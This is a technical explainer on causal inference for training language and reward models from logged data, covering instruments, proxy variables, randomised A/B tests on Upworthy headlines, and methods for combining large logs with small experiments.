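Rater assignment might serve as an instrument if a platform assigns titles at random to moderators, some of whom delete promotional words more readily than others. The instrument fails if the stricter moderators also reject blurred photographs, because the photographs may affect the outcome too. Assignment to a given moderator can also make some deletions more likely and others less likely, because a moderator who is strict about jokes may be lenient about jargon. Rater assignment cannot serve as an instrument when the outcome is the rater's own score, because a generous rater raises the score without any change in the text.

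A valid instrument can also fail when the log omits some records. Suppose the platform's log contains only listings that received at least one enquiry, and both the word and the price affect enquiries. Among those listings, seeing the tip may be correlated with price even though it was shown at random. Li, Wu and colleagues explain in *Two-Stage Shadow Inclusion Estimation* that an ordinary instrument deals with hidden confounding, while this kind of selection calls for a different type, known as a shadow variable.

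### DeconfoundLM

Loghmani, who ran the Monday experiment, also proposed a correction called DeconfoundLM. It estimates how much a recorded confounder contributes to the outcome, subtracts that contribution and trains the reward model on the remainder. An instrument can help with that estimate. The writing tip, by contrast, changes the text itself and works without a record of the confounder.

Loghmani tested the method in a simulation with real sports articles from Microsoft's MIND news dataset. An existing sentiment classifier rated how positive each headline was, and this rating, s, stood for the headline's true quality. Every headline then received an artificial performance score:

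score = s + 0.1p + noise

where p is the popularity of the topic. In the "orthogonal" scenario, popularity depended on whether the headline mentioned a team from the West Coast (1 point), the central states (2) or the East Coast (3), plus noise. In the "entangled" scenario, Loghmani also subtracted 10.5s from popularity, to imitate sad events that draw a large audience.

The paper does not name the instrument, even in its appendix on the simulation. The team's region would qualify if headlines about each region's teams were equally positive, because region would then affect the score only through popularity. An ordinary regression of score on popularity would understate popularity's contribution in the entangled scenario, where the popular stories have the saddest headlines. The instrument avoids this error by using only differences in popularity that are unrelated to sentiment.

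Loghmani trained a small language model against each reward and measured the average sentiment of the headlines it wrote for 3,000 new articles. The model scored 0.45 before any fine-tuning.

| Reward used in training | Orthogonal | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score, uncorrected | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Popularity added to the reward model's text input | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Popularity added to its final layer | 0.82 | 0.52 |
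| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| True sentiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding popularity as an input did surprisingly little in the entangled scenario. At equal popularity, a more positive headline still earns a higher score, so a reward model with both pieces of information could in principle learn the right answer. But the contributions of sentiment and popularity almost cancel, so a model that has learned only one of them may predict hardly better than before. This might explain the failure, though Loghmani did not test it.

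### Is popularity a confounder or a mediator?

The entangled result depends on a choice that the simulation leaves open. Loghmani's formula calculates popularity from the headline's sentiment. Read literally, a gloomier headline makes its topic more popular, so popularity is a mediator. Substituting the formula for popularity into the score gives

score = s + 0.1 · (region points − 10.5s) + noise = −0.05s + 0.1 · region points + noise

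The total effect of sentiment is then slightly negative, so the uncorrected model correctly ignored it. It also correctly mentioned East Coast teams often, since each mention adds 0.3 to the score. Applied to the published sentiment averages and team-name counts, this formula gives an average score of 0.12 for the uncorrected model and 0.04 for DeconfoundLM. The model scored 0.10 before any fine-tuning, so on this reading the correction made it worse.

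Loghmani clearly assumes a different story, in which a sad event causes both the gloomy headline and the large audience. The editor cannot change the event, so popularity is fixed by the time anyone writes the headline. In this story, a more positive headline raises the score by the full amount, and DeconfoundLM's headlines beat the uncorrected model's by 0.36. As with the rental hosts' prices, both stories can produce the same log, so a developer has to know the order of events before subtracting anything.

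The method is also limited because it assumes that the confounder adds a separate amount to the outcome, and that no hidden factor remains once the recorded ones are known. An unrecorded confounder of the text would therefore still distort the reward.

A later version of Loghmani's paper, accepted at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reports that DeconfoundLM had an objective score more than 16% higher than ODIN and other methods under entangled confounding. If this simulation also calculates the confounder from the text, the comparison has the same ambiguity.

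### When the confounding itself changes

An instrument changes the treatment without changing how the outcome responds. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) proposes the reverse, using several environments, such as sites or time periods, where the confounding varies in strength but the treatment has the same effect.

Suppose a news site gives its biggest stories either very short or very long headlines and does not record which stories were big. A big story attracts more extra clicks on weekdays than at weekends:

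| Headline | Weekday click rate | Weekend click rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Medium | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Long | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The headline's own effect is the same on both kinds of day, so it cancels out of the last column, which reflects only the change in confounding. Short and long headlines have the same difference in that column. If that means they also have the same bias, we can compare them directly. Long headlines get 2 points more than short ones, or 1 point per step in length. Comparing long headlines with medium ones on weekdays would have given 5 points for one step.

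Schur and colleagues prove that this works under two main conditions. The differences between environments must determine the bias, and the treatment must still vary among cases with equal differences. Analysts can check the second condition in the data, but not the first. For example, if long headlines also came with better photographs that added 3 points every day, the last column would stay the same and the estimate would rise to 2.5 points per step.

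The method cannot correct for confounding when the treatment is a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a title contains the word "affordable". If titles with and without the word had different values in the last column, the method could not compare them. If the values were equal, the method would treat the raw comparison as free of confounding. It could be more useful for a treatment with many values, or for several features at once, when the hidden factor affects only some combinations of them.

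### Two imperfect records of a hidden factor

A platform without price data may be able to infer prices roughly from other documents. Suppose a classifier uses a cleaner's notes to predict whether a listing is cheap, and is right 80% of the time. Comparing listings with the same predicted label removes only about a fifth of the 13.5-point bias, and the word still appears to raise bookings by 7.7 points. The rest of the bias remains because many listings labeled cheap are actually luxury ones, and within each label the word is still more common among the cheap listings.

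Proximal inference solves this problem with two proxies of the hidden factor, W and Q. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) sets out the conditions. Among listings with the same price and the same recorded factors, W and Q must be unrelated to each other, W must be unrelated to the treatment, and Q must be unrelated to the outcome once the treatment is also known. Both proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden factor.

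A linear model shows why two proxies are enough. Let U be the hidden factor, and suppose that Y = τT + γU + noise and W = λU + noise. Among listings with the same T and Q, the averages are

E[Y | T, Q] = τT + γ · E[U | T, Q]

E[W | T, Q] = λ · E[U | T, Q]

Using the second equation to replace the hidden average in the first gives

E[Y | T, Q] = τT + (γ/λ) · E[W | T, Q]

The analyst can therefore predict W from T and Q, then regress Y on T and the predicted W. The coefficient on T is the causal effect, and the analyst doesn't need to know how accurate the proxies are.

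In the rental log, let W be the label from the cleaner's notes and Q the label that another classifier derives from a separate inspection report. Guests see neither document. Each label is right 80% of the time.

| Title | Label from inspection report | Listings | Booked | Labelled cheap from cleaner's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "affordable" | Cheap | 660 | 27.4% | 78.2% |
| With "affordable" | Luxury | 240 | 21.3% | 60.0% |
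| Without it | Cheap | 340 | 20.5% | 48.2% |
| Without it | Luxury | 760 | 12.9% | 23.2% |

Among titles with the word, the booking rate is 6.1 points higher when the last column is 78.2% than when it is 60.0%, or about 3.3 points for every 10. Based on the cleaner's notes, 50% of the whole log is labeled "cheap". Extending the line from 60% down to 50% gives a booking rate of 18% if every title had the word. The same steps for the other titles give 21%, so the word again lowers the booking rate by 3 points.

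With 2,000 listings, the extrapolation raises the standard error to about 5 points, roughly twice what it is when the log includes prices.

### Finding proxies in text

The usual objection to proximal inference is that suitable proxies are hard to find. Chen and colleagues propose making them from text. Their example compares two treatments for blood clots using records that don't show whether a patient has an irregular heart rhythm, an important confounder. For each patient, they take two separate documents written before treatment, such as a heart scan report and nursing notes. They then use a different language model on each document to predict whether the patient has the condition.

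Using a single document for both answers breaks the method, because an odd phrase could cause both models to make the same error. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, separate documents gave estimates of 1.30 and 1.34, with confidence intervals that contained the true effect. A shared document gave 1.43 and 1.41, with intervals that did not. Text written after the treatment is also unsafe to use, because it may describe the result.

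Chen and colleagues found that using one language model to read both documents gave more biased estimates than using two models, although one could work in theory. They tested this on real hospital notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. They suspect that the single model tended to give similar answers whatever the notes contained.

Chen and colleagues also suggest a check on the proxies. If both carry information about the same hidden factor, they should agree more often than chance, so the odds ratio between them should be above 1. A very high ratio suggests that they share something else. In one set of hospital notes that failed the check, a patient's lung cancer had influenced both documents. Chen and colleagues set the upper limit at 2 in their experiments, and the two combinations of notes and models that passed had low bias.

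That limit would not suit every log. The two rental labels satisfy all the conditions, yet their odds ratio is about 4.5 because both are fairly accurate. If half the listings are cheap, any two independent labels that are each right more than 71% of the time would exceed the limit. Chen and colleagues let the analyst choose the limit, so the analyst needs some idea of how accurate the proxies are.

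A chatbot company could try the method on users' expertise by taking two earlier conversations with each user and applying two models, one to each conversation. It would have to make sure the chatbot had no access to the conversation used to produce W, because that text could then influence the reply directly. A shared topic or mood could also link the two conversations independently of expertise.

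### Learning a policy from confounded records

A developer can use a causal estimate to choose a policy. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) does this for a new setting where nobody has yet tried the policy, using logs from other settings. In one version, the first log matches the new setting in how the outcome responds to an action and an additional measurement, and the second matches it in how that measurement is distributed. Neither log is sufficient alone, so the method estimates the response from the first and averages it over the measurements in the second.

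Hidden factors still confound the first log, so the method needs instruments for both the action and the measurement. It looks for a reward function whose predictions are correct on average at every value of the instruments. For only one reward function to fit, the instruments must satisfy a condition called completeness, meaning they vary in enough ways to tell any two reward functions apart. A related version, for cases where the action affects the additional measurement, also needs proxies.

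Completeness is hard to satisfy for text. The writing tip is either shown or not, so a reward function has only two averages to match, and countless functions of a whole title would match both. A developer could assume a simple reward function with a few features, but the result would depend on that assumption.

Liao and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst-case value among all the reward functions that fit the data closely enough. This resembles Kallus and Zhou's cautious approach, but the worst case covers sampling error and gaps in the log instead of hidden confounding. The method assumes that the instruments and proxies are valid, so if the tip also led hosts to replace their photographs, the worst case would not cover the resulting error.

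Shao acknowledges that real data may not satisfy the strong assumptions behind instruments. When those assumptions fail and the log comes from experts, Shao suggests imitating the experts' decisions instead of estimating what each decision achieved. Imitation also needs care, because the experts may have acted on information missing from the log. A news site could train a model to write as its best editors do, but imitation alone would not show which of the editors' habits attract readers.

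## Randomising what readers see

A news site can find out which headlines attract readers by choosing at random which headline each reader sees. Companies call this an A/B test when they use it to compare versions of a live product. Randomising removes hidden confounding even if nobody can identify the hidden factors, but it uses up traffic and can fail in ways that are easy to miss.

### Why chance assignment works

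In the rental log, the raw gap between titles with and without "affordable" combined the word's effect with a 12.7-point advantage those listings already had. Suppose the platform instead tosses a coin for each of its 2,000 listings and puts the word in the title if the coin lands heads. Price no longer influences which titles carry the word, so on average both groups have the same mixture of prices:

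| | Titles with "affordable" | Booked | Titles without it | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 500 | 140 (28%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Luxury | 500 | 40 (8%) | 500 | 60 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 210 (21%) |

The bottom row now shows the 3-point loss directly, even if the platform never recorded a price. Location, photographs and factors that nobody has thought of don't need to be recorded either, because none of them can influence the coin. In potential-outcomes notation, the coin makes T independent of Y(0) and Y(1), so E[Y(0) | T = 1] equals E[Y(0) | T = 0] and the baseline difference is zero.

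A real coin would not split the listings this evenly. The share of cheap listings would typically differ between the groups by about 2 points, which would move the result by about 0.4 points. The standard error of about 1.8 points already includes this variation, and it shrinks as the experiment grows. Collecting more log data would not shrink the log's 13.5-point bias.

### What to randomise, and how often

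A developer should randomise whatever the decision is about. A site choosing between headlines randomises the text, and a company choosing between chatbots randomises the model, as Meta did in its heart test. Joachims and colleagues randomised the position of search results to learn how much position affects clicks. A platform can also choose at random which users judge a reply, so that experts no longer judge mainly replies to experts' prompts.

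A language model that samples its words already randomises its replies to some extent. If the log records everything the model received, two different replies to the same input differ only by chance. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* that this randomness is often local, so the log may contain many wordings of one kind of reply and hardly any replies of another kind. Their method sorts texts into a few broad strategies and learns which strategy works best in each context. The original system then generates replies until one fits the chosen strategy, which takes 20 attempts on average if it uses that strategy 5% of the time. The log contains no evidence about strategies the system never uses.

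The developer also has to decide how often to randomise. Randomising every message gives the most comparisons and suits headlines. It suits chatbots less well, because one reply affects the rest of the conversation and a user may react to a sudden change of tone. Assigning each user to one version avoids these problems and lets the developer measure whether people come back. In the registered trial *LLMs and e-mail marketing* (Dube and X, 2023), each reader stays with one kind of newsletter for two weeks. A site can also switch everyone between versions by the hour or day, which helps when users influence one another but leaves far fewer units to compare.

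### How many messages a test needs

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a test needs about

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

messages in each group, or arm. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the extra 0.84 means that a real difference of the chosen size will pass that mark four times out of five.

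Suppose 0.1% of replies receive a heart and the developer wants to detect a 10% rise, to 0.11%. The bracket is about 0.0021 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so each arm needs about 1.6 million messages. The developer would expect about 1,650 hearts in one arm and 1,810 in the other, and the standard deviation of that gap is about 59.

If the test randomises users instead of messages, it needs more data, because messages from the same person tend to resemble each other. With m messages per user and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of messages grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which raises the requirement to 2.4 million messages per arm.

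Larger effects take far fewer messages to detect. A 28% rise from the same base rate needs only about 230,000 messages per arm, while a 1% rise needs about 158 million. With a million independent prompts per version, the minimum in the test by Han and colleagues, an experiment would have only a 56% chance of detecting the smaller of their two gains, 9.7%.

Many real tests are too small. The news site Upworthy tested headlines between January 2013 and April 2015, and researchers later published an archive of 32,487 of these tests. According to *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), Upworthy did not calculate in advance how much traffic a test needed. The average headline had about 3,600 impressions and a click rate of 1.35%. At that size, a comparison of two headlines reliably detects a difference only if one draws about 65% more clicks than the other.

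Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 3,600 impressions per headline, the observed gap must be about 40% to be significant. If one headline is really 20% better, any significant result in its favour will show at least double its true advantage. A developer who trains on significant pairs will usually have the right winner, but the measured size of its advantage will be unreliable.

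### When the coin is broken

Random assignment can fail without anyone noticing. Matias (2024), one of the researchers behind the Upworthy archive, reports that an outside scholar found tests whose headlines had received suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions. If a test splits 7,000 impressions evenly at random, a split at least as uneven as 3,700 to 3,300 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. Comparing impression counts takes little effort, and every developer should do it before looking at clicks.

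The team's best guess is that the problem came from a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache probably stored a page with one headline and showed it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with the next headline. Which headline readers saw then depended on when they visited, so time of day could confound the comparison. The *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* dates the problem to between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014, and estimates that it may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. Seven research teams reran their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially. The Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive* page now discourages researchers from using data from that period for confirmatory work.

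### Moving traffic during a test

A test has a cost, because some readers see the worse version until it ends. Upworthy's tests took up 22.9% of its traffic. Many companies reduce the cost with adaptive allocation, which moves readers towards the better version as results come in. A common rule shows the next reader the headline with the highest value of

click rate so far + α · √( ln t / n )

where t is the number of readers so far, n is how many of them saw this headline, and α controls the amount of exploration. The second term gives a rarely shown headline the benefit of the doubt.

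This rule starts with no information about the headlines, so it wastes early traffic on bad ones. LOLA starts with a language model's predicted click rate for each headline and treats it as a set of imaginary impressions. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 1% and the developer counts this as 1,000 impressions with 10 clicks. If the headline then gets 10 clicks from its first 500 real readers, the estimate is 20 out of 1,500, or 1.3%, instead of the 2% from real readers alone. LOLA calculates the optimistic value both with and without the imaginary impressions and uses the lower one, so an inflated prediction cannot keep a bad headline in use for long.

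Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in simulations based on Upworthy's results, not on a live site. With few readers, it got 8–9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test and 6–7% more than the adaptive rule without predictions. With more readers, these advantages fell to 4–5% and 2–3%, respectively.

Adaptive tests can make timing a confounder in training data. Suppose headlines A and B are equally good, but B has a lucky start. The algorithm shows each to half the readers on Saturday, then shows B to 90% of them on Sunday. If both days have equal traffic and readers click 2% of the time on Saturday and 4% on Sunday, B's overall click rate is 3.3% and A's is 2.3%, because a larger share of B's views came on Sunday. The site can correct for this by recording the probability of showing each headline and weighting each view by the inverse of that probability, which brings both rates to 3%. It should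 also keep every probability above some minimum, or the weights become very large.

### Spillovers, novelty and ethics

Spillovers between listings can make even a perfectly randomised result misleading. Suppose 400 guests want to book and half of a platform's 2,000 listings get vivid titles. Those 1,000 listings receive 220 bookings and the other 1,000 receive 180, an apparent gain of 4 percentage points in the booking rate. If the number of guests is fixed, giving every listing a vivid title would leave the total at 400 bookings. The platform could avoid this problem by assigning whole cities to one style of title, but a test in 40 cities would have only 40 units to randomise.

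Readers can also pass a text on, and a test that counts only the first reader's click doesn't measure how the text then spreads. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading on a social network* (2024) uses Upworthy's tests to study which features attract clicks and how testing changes the mix of content that spreads through a network.

People may respond to a change simply because it is new. If an informal tone raises replies by 10% in the first week and 2% in the fourth, a model trained on the first week's data will overvalue informality. Developers can check for this by plotting the effect against the time since each user first saw the change. The outcome may also take longer to appear. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three experiments with a video game company and more than a million users. AI-revised emails raised open rates by up to 22% and click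 rates by up to 20%, but the effects on long-term retention varied.

Some tests would be wrong to run. Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one, and some of them get the worse version. This matters little when a site compares two honest headlines, but a company shouldn't flatter distressed users just to measure whether they return. Loghmani mentions messages that remind patients to take their medicine, which could help a lot if written well, but ethical concerns can make them difficult to test. A company can reduce the risk by testing only texts it would be willing to show everyone, leaving out sensitive conversations and stopping early if it sees harm. It then has no experimental evidence about the conversations it left out, which a model trained on the results may still have to handle.

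### Training on the results of tests

In marketing, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes fine-tuning on A/B tests as the standard way to make a model write engaging text. Loghmani reports that Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) did this with email subject lines, and that their model's lines had a higher click-through rate than lines written by people.

An experiment can also test a model trained on a log. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes a model trained on an online wine retailer's most successful emails from five years. In an experiment, the model's emails performed about as well as new ones by human writers and cost far less. Some of the old emails may have succeeded because of the wine or the discount. The experiment shows that the model was good enough to use, but not whether it had learned why the old emails worked.

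The Upworthy archive shows how much a model can learn from randomised results. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, left out the tests from the doubtful period and trained models on those from before October 2014. The models then had to pick the winner in 2,892 later pairs with clearly different click rates:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
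| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on test results | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on test results | 86.5% |

Picking the best of all the headlines in a test is harder, because many are nearly tied. The trained 8B model picked the best one 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Simulated readers are not yet a good substitute for real ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when language models could replace the people in a test. Jung and An report that Persson and colleagues found a model's unadjusted answers recovered only 39% of an effect measured in the Upworthy data.

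One of Jung and An's training methods shows how to use test results without crediting a headline for its story. It sets the probability of a click at

σ(α + ℓ)

where ℓ is the headline's score and α is the appeal of the story. Each test has its own α, which all its headlines share, so a popular story raises α and leaves ℓ alone. This method got 87.4% of the pairs right, too close to 86.5% to establish a difference. Jung and An also tried a single α for the whole archive, which could have shown how much accuracy depends on separating the headline from the story. Accuracy fell by 34 points, but the training had failed to converge, so the figure is no use as a measure of confounding.

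### What a log loses

Loghmani used the archive to estimate what a developer loses by having only a log. He collected pairs of headlines from the same test whose click rates differed significantly, and trained models on 24,842 of these pairs to pick the winner. He then simulated a log by keeping one random headline from each test in the training set, and trained other models to predict its click rate. He compared all the models on 8,387 held-out pairs using AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The largest model scored 0.82 when trained on pairs and 0.74 when trained on the log.

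The log is confounded because a headline's click rate depends on its story and when it ran, as well as on its wording. Average click rates varied a lot from month to month, and the variation was almost identical in separate parts of the data. A model can therefore learn to favour words that were common in months when click rates were high.

But confounding may not explain all of the 0.08 gap, since the log also had only about a quarter as many headlines as the pairs. (Loghmani gives both 7,285 and 8,499 as the number kept, compared with 27,745 in the pairs, but only the first matches his figure of 26%.) The smaller number probably explains little of the gap, because Loghmani trained only a final layer on top of a language model's fixed representation of each headline. When Jung and An kept a quarter of the training pairs, the accuracy of a similar classifier fell only from 74.7% to 73.6%.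 Ye and colleagues also found a small loss with such a model. But Jung and An's fine-tuned 8B model fell from 86.5% to 77.8%, so the amount of data would matter much more to a developer who trains the whole model.

The lack of paired comparisons probably matters more. Suppose one story gets a click rate of about 1% and another about 3%, while a good headline adds 0.2 points to either. Comparing two headlines for the same story cancels out the story's appeal. In the log, differences in appeal obscure the headline's much smaller effect, even if good headlines are equally common on both kinds of story and there is therefore no confounding. The training task also differed. When Jung and An trained a model to predict click rates with each test's average subtracted, it got 82.7% of pairs right, about 4 points lower than their model that compared headlines directly.

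Confounding could also be worse in a real log than in Loghmani's. His models received a summary of the story and the date it was posted, so they had some chance to adjust for both. He also picked at random which headline to keep, whereas an editor would choose with the story and its audience in mind.

### Choosing the penalty

Loghmani's models had the lowest error on held-out log records when the penalty on large weights was 18,000, but they ranked randomised pairs best when it was 50,000. Loghmani attributes this difference to confounding, since monthly patterns help a model predict the log but not choose between two headlines for one story. In support of this, he found that the models' predictions followed the monthly averages less closely under strong penalties, and that ranking was best only at penalties strong enough to have this effect.

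Another possible explanation is that a strong penalty pulls every prediction towards the average, which can increase the error without changing the order. A model that predicts 1.2% and 1.4% for two headlines ranks them the same way as one that predicts 1.0% and 1.6%. The penalty that gives the lowest error could therefore differ from the one that gives the best ranking, even in a log with no confounding. Under either explanation, a developer who wants to rank texts should choose the penalty using randomised comparisons, and keep a separate set for the final evaluation.

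In describing the monthly changes, Loghmani links a rise in traffic "toward the end of 2023" to a US election, but the archive ends in April 2015. He may have meant 2013, but there was no national election that autumn, and the rise would fall in the period when the cache probably disrupted random assignment. His totals match those for the whole archive, so he appears to have included the doubtful tests. Other teams' results hardly changed when they removed these tests, but nobody has reported the same check for his.

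### Evidence from advertising

Researchers have compared logs with experiments on a larger scale in advertising, and the estimates from the logs were poor. Advertising platforms try to show each advertisement to people who are likely to buy, which creates strong confounding. Suppose 2% of the people who saw an advertisement bought the product, compared with 1% of those who did not see it. The advertisement would seem to have doubled the purchase rate. But if 1.8% of the people who saw it would have bought anyway, it raised their purchases by only 11%.

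Zettelmeyer, Gordon and colleagues could not reliably remove this kind of bias in the study of Facebook experiments described earlier, even with thousands of recorded features per user. Few companies that train language models record in such detail why each reader saw each text.

This is compatible with Loghmani's more encouraging result. His models only had to rank headlines correctly, which a model can often do even when its estimates of the size of each effect are far off. A log may therefore be good enough for choosing which headlines to test, but poor for estimating how many clicks they will add. Even the ranking can be wrong when confounding is strong, as it was for "affordable".

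### What randomisation leaves unsolved

A model trained on clicks learns to get clicks, even when the headlines were shown to readers at random. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on A/B-tested headlines raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. A small effect could be enough to cause this, since the formula for the optimum under DPO, with β at 0.1, implies that a word that wins 62% of otherwise equal comparisons would spread that far. "Shocking" may really attract clicks, in which case the test measured its effect correctly and the site's mistake was choosing clicks as the outcome.

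To address this, the project gives the model hypotheses about why some headlines engage readers, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist, after checking that each one improves what the model writes. Human judges preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and the ordinary fine-tuned ones 31.5% of the time. The new headlines also contained less clickbait, although nobody had trained the model to avoid it. The method makes the model's behaviour more sensible, but the site still has to decide whether clicks are the right goal.

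Randomising whole texts also doesn't separate the effects of their features, as with the polite replies earlier. In Jung and An's data, headlines with a question mark lost more often than others for the same story. But Upworthy's editors chose the words, and their questions may also have been vaguer than their statements, which could explain some of the losses.

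## Combining a large log with a small experiment

A news site may have millions of clicks in its log and only a few thousand from a randomised experiment. Estimates from the log are precise but may be biased, while the experiment's are unbiased but may be too noisy to use. Combining the two can reduce the error if the log's bias is small compared with the experiment's noise, or if the bias is simple enough to correct using the experiment.

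### How much weight to give the log

The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two estimates:

combined = (1 − λ) · experiment + λ · log

Let s be the experiment's standard error and b the log's bias, and suppose the log is so large that its own random error is negligible. The mean squared error is then (1 − λ)²s² + λ²b², which is lowest when

λ = s² / (s² + b²)

If s is 2 percentage points and b is 1 point, the best weight on the log is 0.8. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is then 0.9 points, compared with 2 for the experiment alone and 1 for the log alone. But if the bias were 10 points, the same weight would give a typical error of 8 points.

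The developer doesn't know the bias b. The natural way to estimate it is to take the difference between the log's estimate and the experiment's, but that difference includes all of the experiment's noise. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out that when the two sources are independent, estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating the effect itself. It follows that no way of combining them can beat the experiment alone at every level of bias. Each method has what they call a bias threshold, above which it does worse than the experiment.

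Checking whether the log and the experiment give significantly different answers is a weak safeguard. Even with a very large log, a test at the 5% level would miss a bias of twice the experiment's standard error about half the time.

### Pooling by cross-validation

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, use the experimental data to choose the weight λ. They split the experiment into, say, five parts and set one aside. For each candidate λ, they combine the log with the other four parts and measure the gap between the result and the estimate from the part they set aside. They repeat this with each part set aside in turn and keep the λ with the smallest average squared gap.

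In their simulations, when the log's bias was about 0.8 of the experiment's standard error, pooling cut the mean squared error by 10–35% compared with using the experiment alone. Enlarging the experiment by 11–54% would have the same effect. The two approaches had equal error when the bias was about 1.2 standard errors. At about 2 standard errors, pooling's mean squared error was 1.2 to 1.8 times that of the experiment alone.

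By this measure, the rental log without prices would be almost useless, because its bias of 13.5 points exceeds 1.2 standard errors for any experiment on more than about 50 listings.

A larger log does not remove this limit. Yang and colleagues prove that if a method keeps its error within a fixed multiple of the error from using the experiment alone, at every level of bias, then its mean squared error can fall no faster than in inverse proportion to the size of the experiment. This holds however many records the log has, even if they are unbiased.

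A test on real data by Yang and colleagues shows how cross-validation can go wrong. In a randomised trial of a job training programme with 445 people, training raised yearly earnings by about $1,700. They combined the trial with survey data on people who had not taken part. When they used one survey as the comparison group without adjustment, training appeared to lower earnings by $15,205, and cross-validation correctly gave the survey almost no weight. After they adjusted for age, schooling, earlier earnings and other factors, the estimated effect from the survey comparison was $4. Cross-validation then gave the survey a weight of about 0.8, and the combined estimate was $1,282.

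They interpret the survey's high weight as a sign that adjustment had made it useful. But the adjusted estimate of $4 is far from the trial's answer, and the trial may have been too small to rule it out. In artificial data modelled on this case, where they knew the true effect, pooling the survey with the trial raised the typical error from about $650 to $730. Pooling with another survey, whose adjusted estimate was $1,066, lowered the error to about $620.

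### Learning a correction

A log with a large bias can still be useful if the bias follows a simple pattern. Suppose question headlines appear to raise a news site's hit rate by 12 points in sport, 4 in politics and 9 in business. The site runs a trial in sport and politics only, and finds true effects of 7 and −1. The log overstated both effects by 5 points, so the site subtracts 5 from the business figure and gets 4.

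Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, turn this idea into a general method. Let ω(x) be the apparent effect in the log among cases with recorded features x, and τ(x) the true effect. The method has two steps:

1. Estimate ω(x) from the log with any suitable model, however complex.
2. Use the trial to fit a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of the features, for the difference τ(x) − ω(x). Then add it to the log's estimate.

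In the second step, the analyst estimates τ for each person in the trial from that person's single outcome, Y. If a fair coin flip decided who was treated, the analyst can use 2Y for each treated person and −2Y for each untreated person. Each estimate is very noisy, but among people with the same features the estimates average to the true effect. The analyst then subtracts ω(x) from each estimate and regresses the difference on the features.

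Because the log covers every kind of case, only the correction has to be extended beyond the trial. An analyst could instead fit the effect itself on the trial and extend that, but a small trial may cover too few kinds of case to reveal a complicated pattern. Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true effect as both datasets grow, provided the correction has the assumed form and the trial's features vary enough to determine it. Assuming a form for the correction is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, which is the special case where the correction is zero. The correction cannot be checked against the trial outside the cases the trial covers. If editors of business stories choose questions for different reasons, the figure of 4 points could be badly wrong.

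They tested the method on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. The small trial was a random sample of rural and inner-city pupils. To create a confounded log, they took other pupils, including urban and suburban ones, and removed the better-scoring half of those in small classes. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than those from either dataset alone. Removing the top half in both kinds of area favoured the method, because it probably made the bias similar in both.

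Applying the method to text requires a short list of features. A language model represents text with thousands of numbers, and fitting a correction with a separate coefficient for each one would require far more randomised ratings than a small trial provides.

### Training the writing model

A developer usually wants to train a model, as well as estimate an effect. Lin and colleagues believe they were the first to treat the training of language models on human preferences as a causal inference problem. The average response they aim to maximise, which they call the value of a model π, is

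V(π) = Σ π(x) · g(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the model writes text x, and g(x) is the average response if everyone in the population read x. The sum runs over all possible texts.

An experiment that showed text x with probability p(x) can be used to estimate this value without asking anyone to read the new model's texts. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

V(π) = E[ (π(X) / p(X)) · Y ]

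where the average is over the experiment's readers. The ratio π(X)/p(X), called an importance weight, counts a response more heavily if the new model writes that text more often than the experiment showed it. Causal preference optimization (CPO) trains the model to maximise this weighted average.

Suppose a rental platform randomly sends guests one of two replies, and wants the value of a model that writes the first reply 80% of the time:

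| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the experiment | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under the new model | 80% | 20% |
| Importance weight | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Guests satisfied in the experiment | 60% | 20% |
| Satisfaction predicted from a confounded log | 30% | 70% |

The weighted average is ½ × 1.6 × 60% + ½ × 0.4 × 20% = 52%, which is the share of guests the new model would satisfy.

The second method, DR-CPO, adds a doubly robust correction, so it can also use predictions ĝ from a model fitted to a log:

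V(π) = E[ (π(X) / p(X)) · (Y − ĝ(X)) ] + Σ π(x) · ĝ(x)

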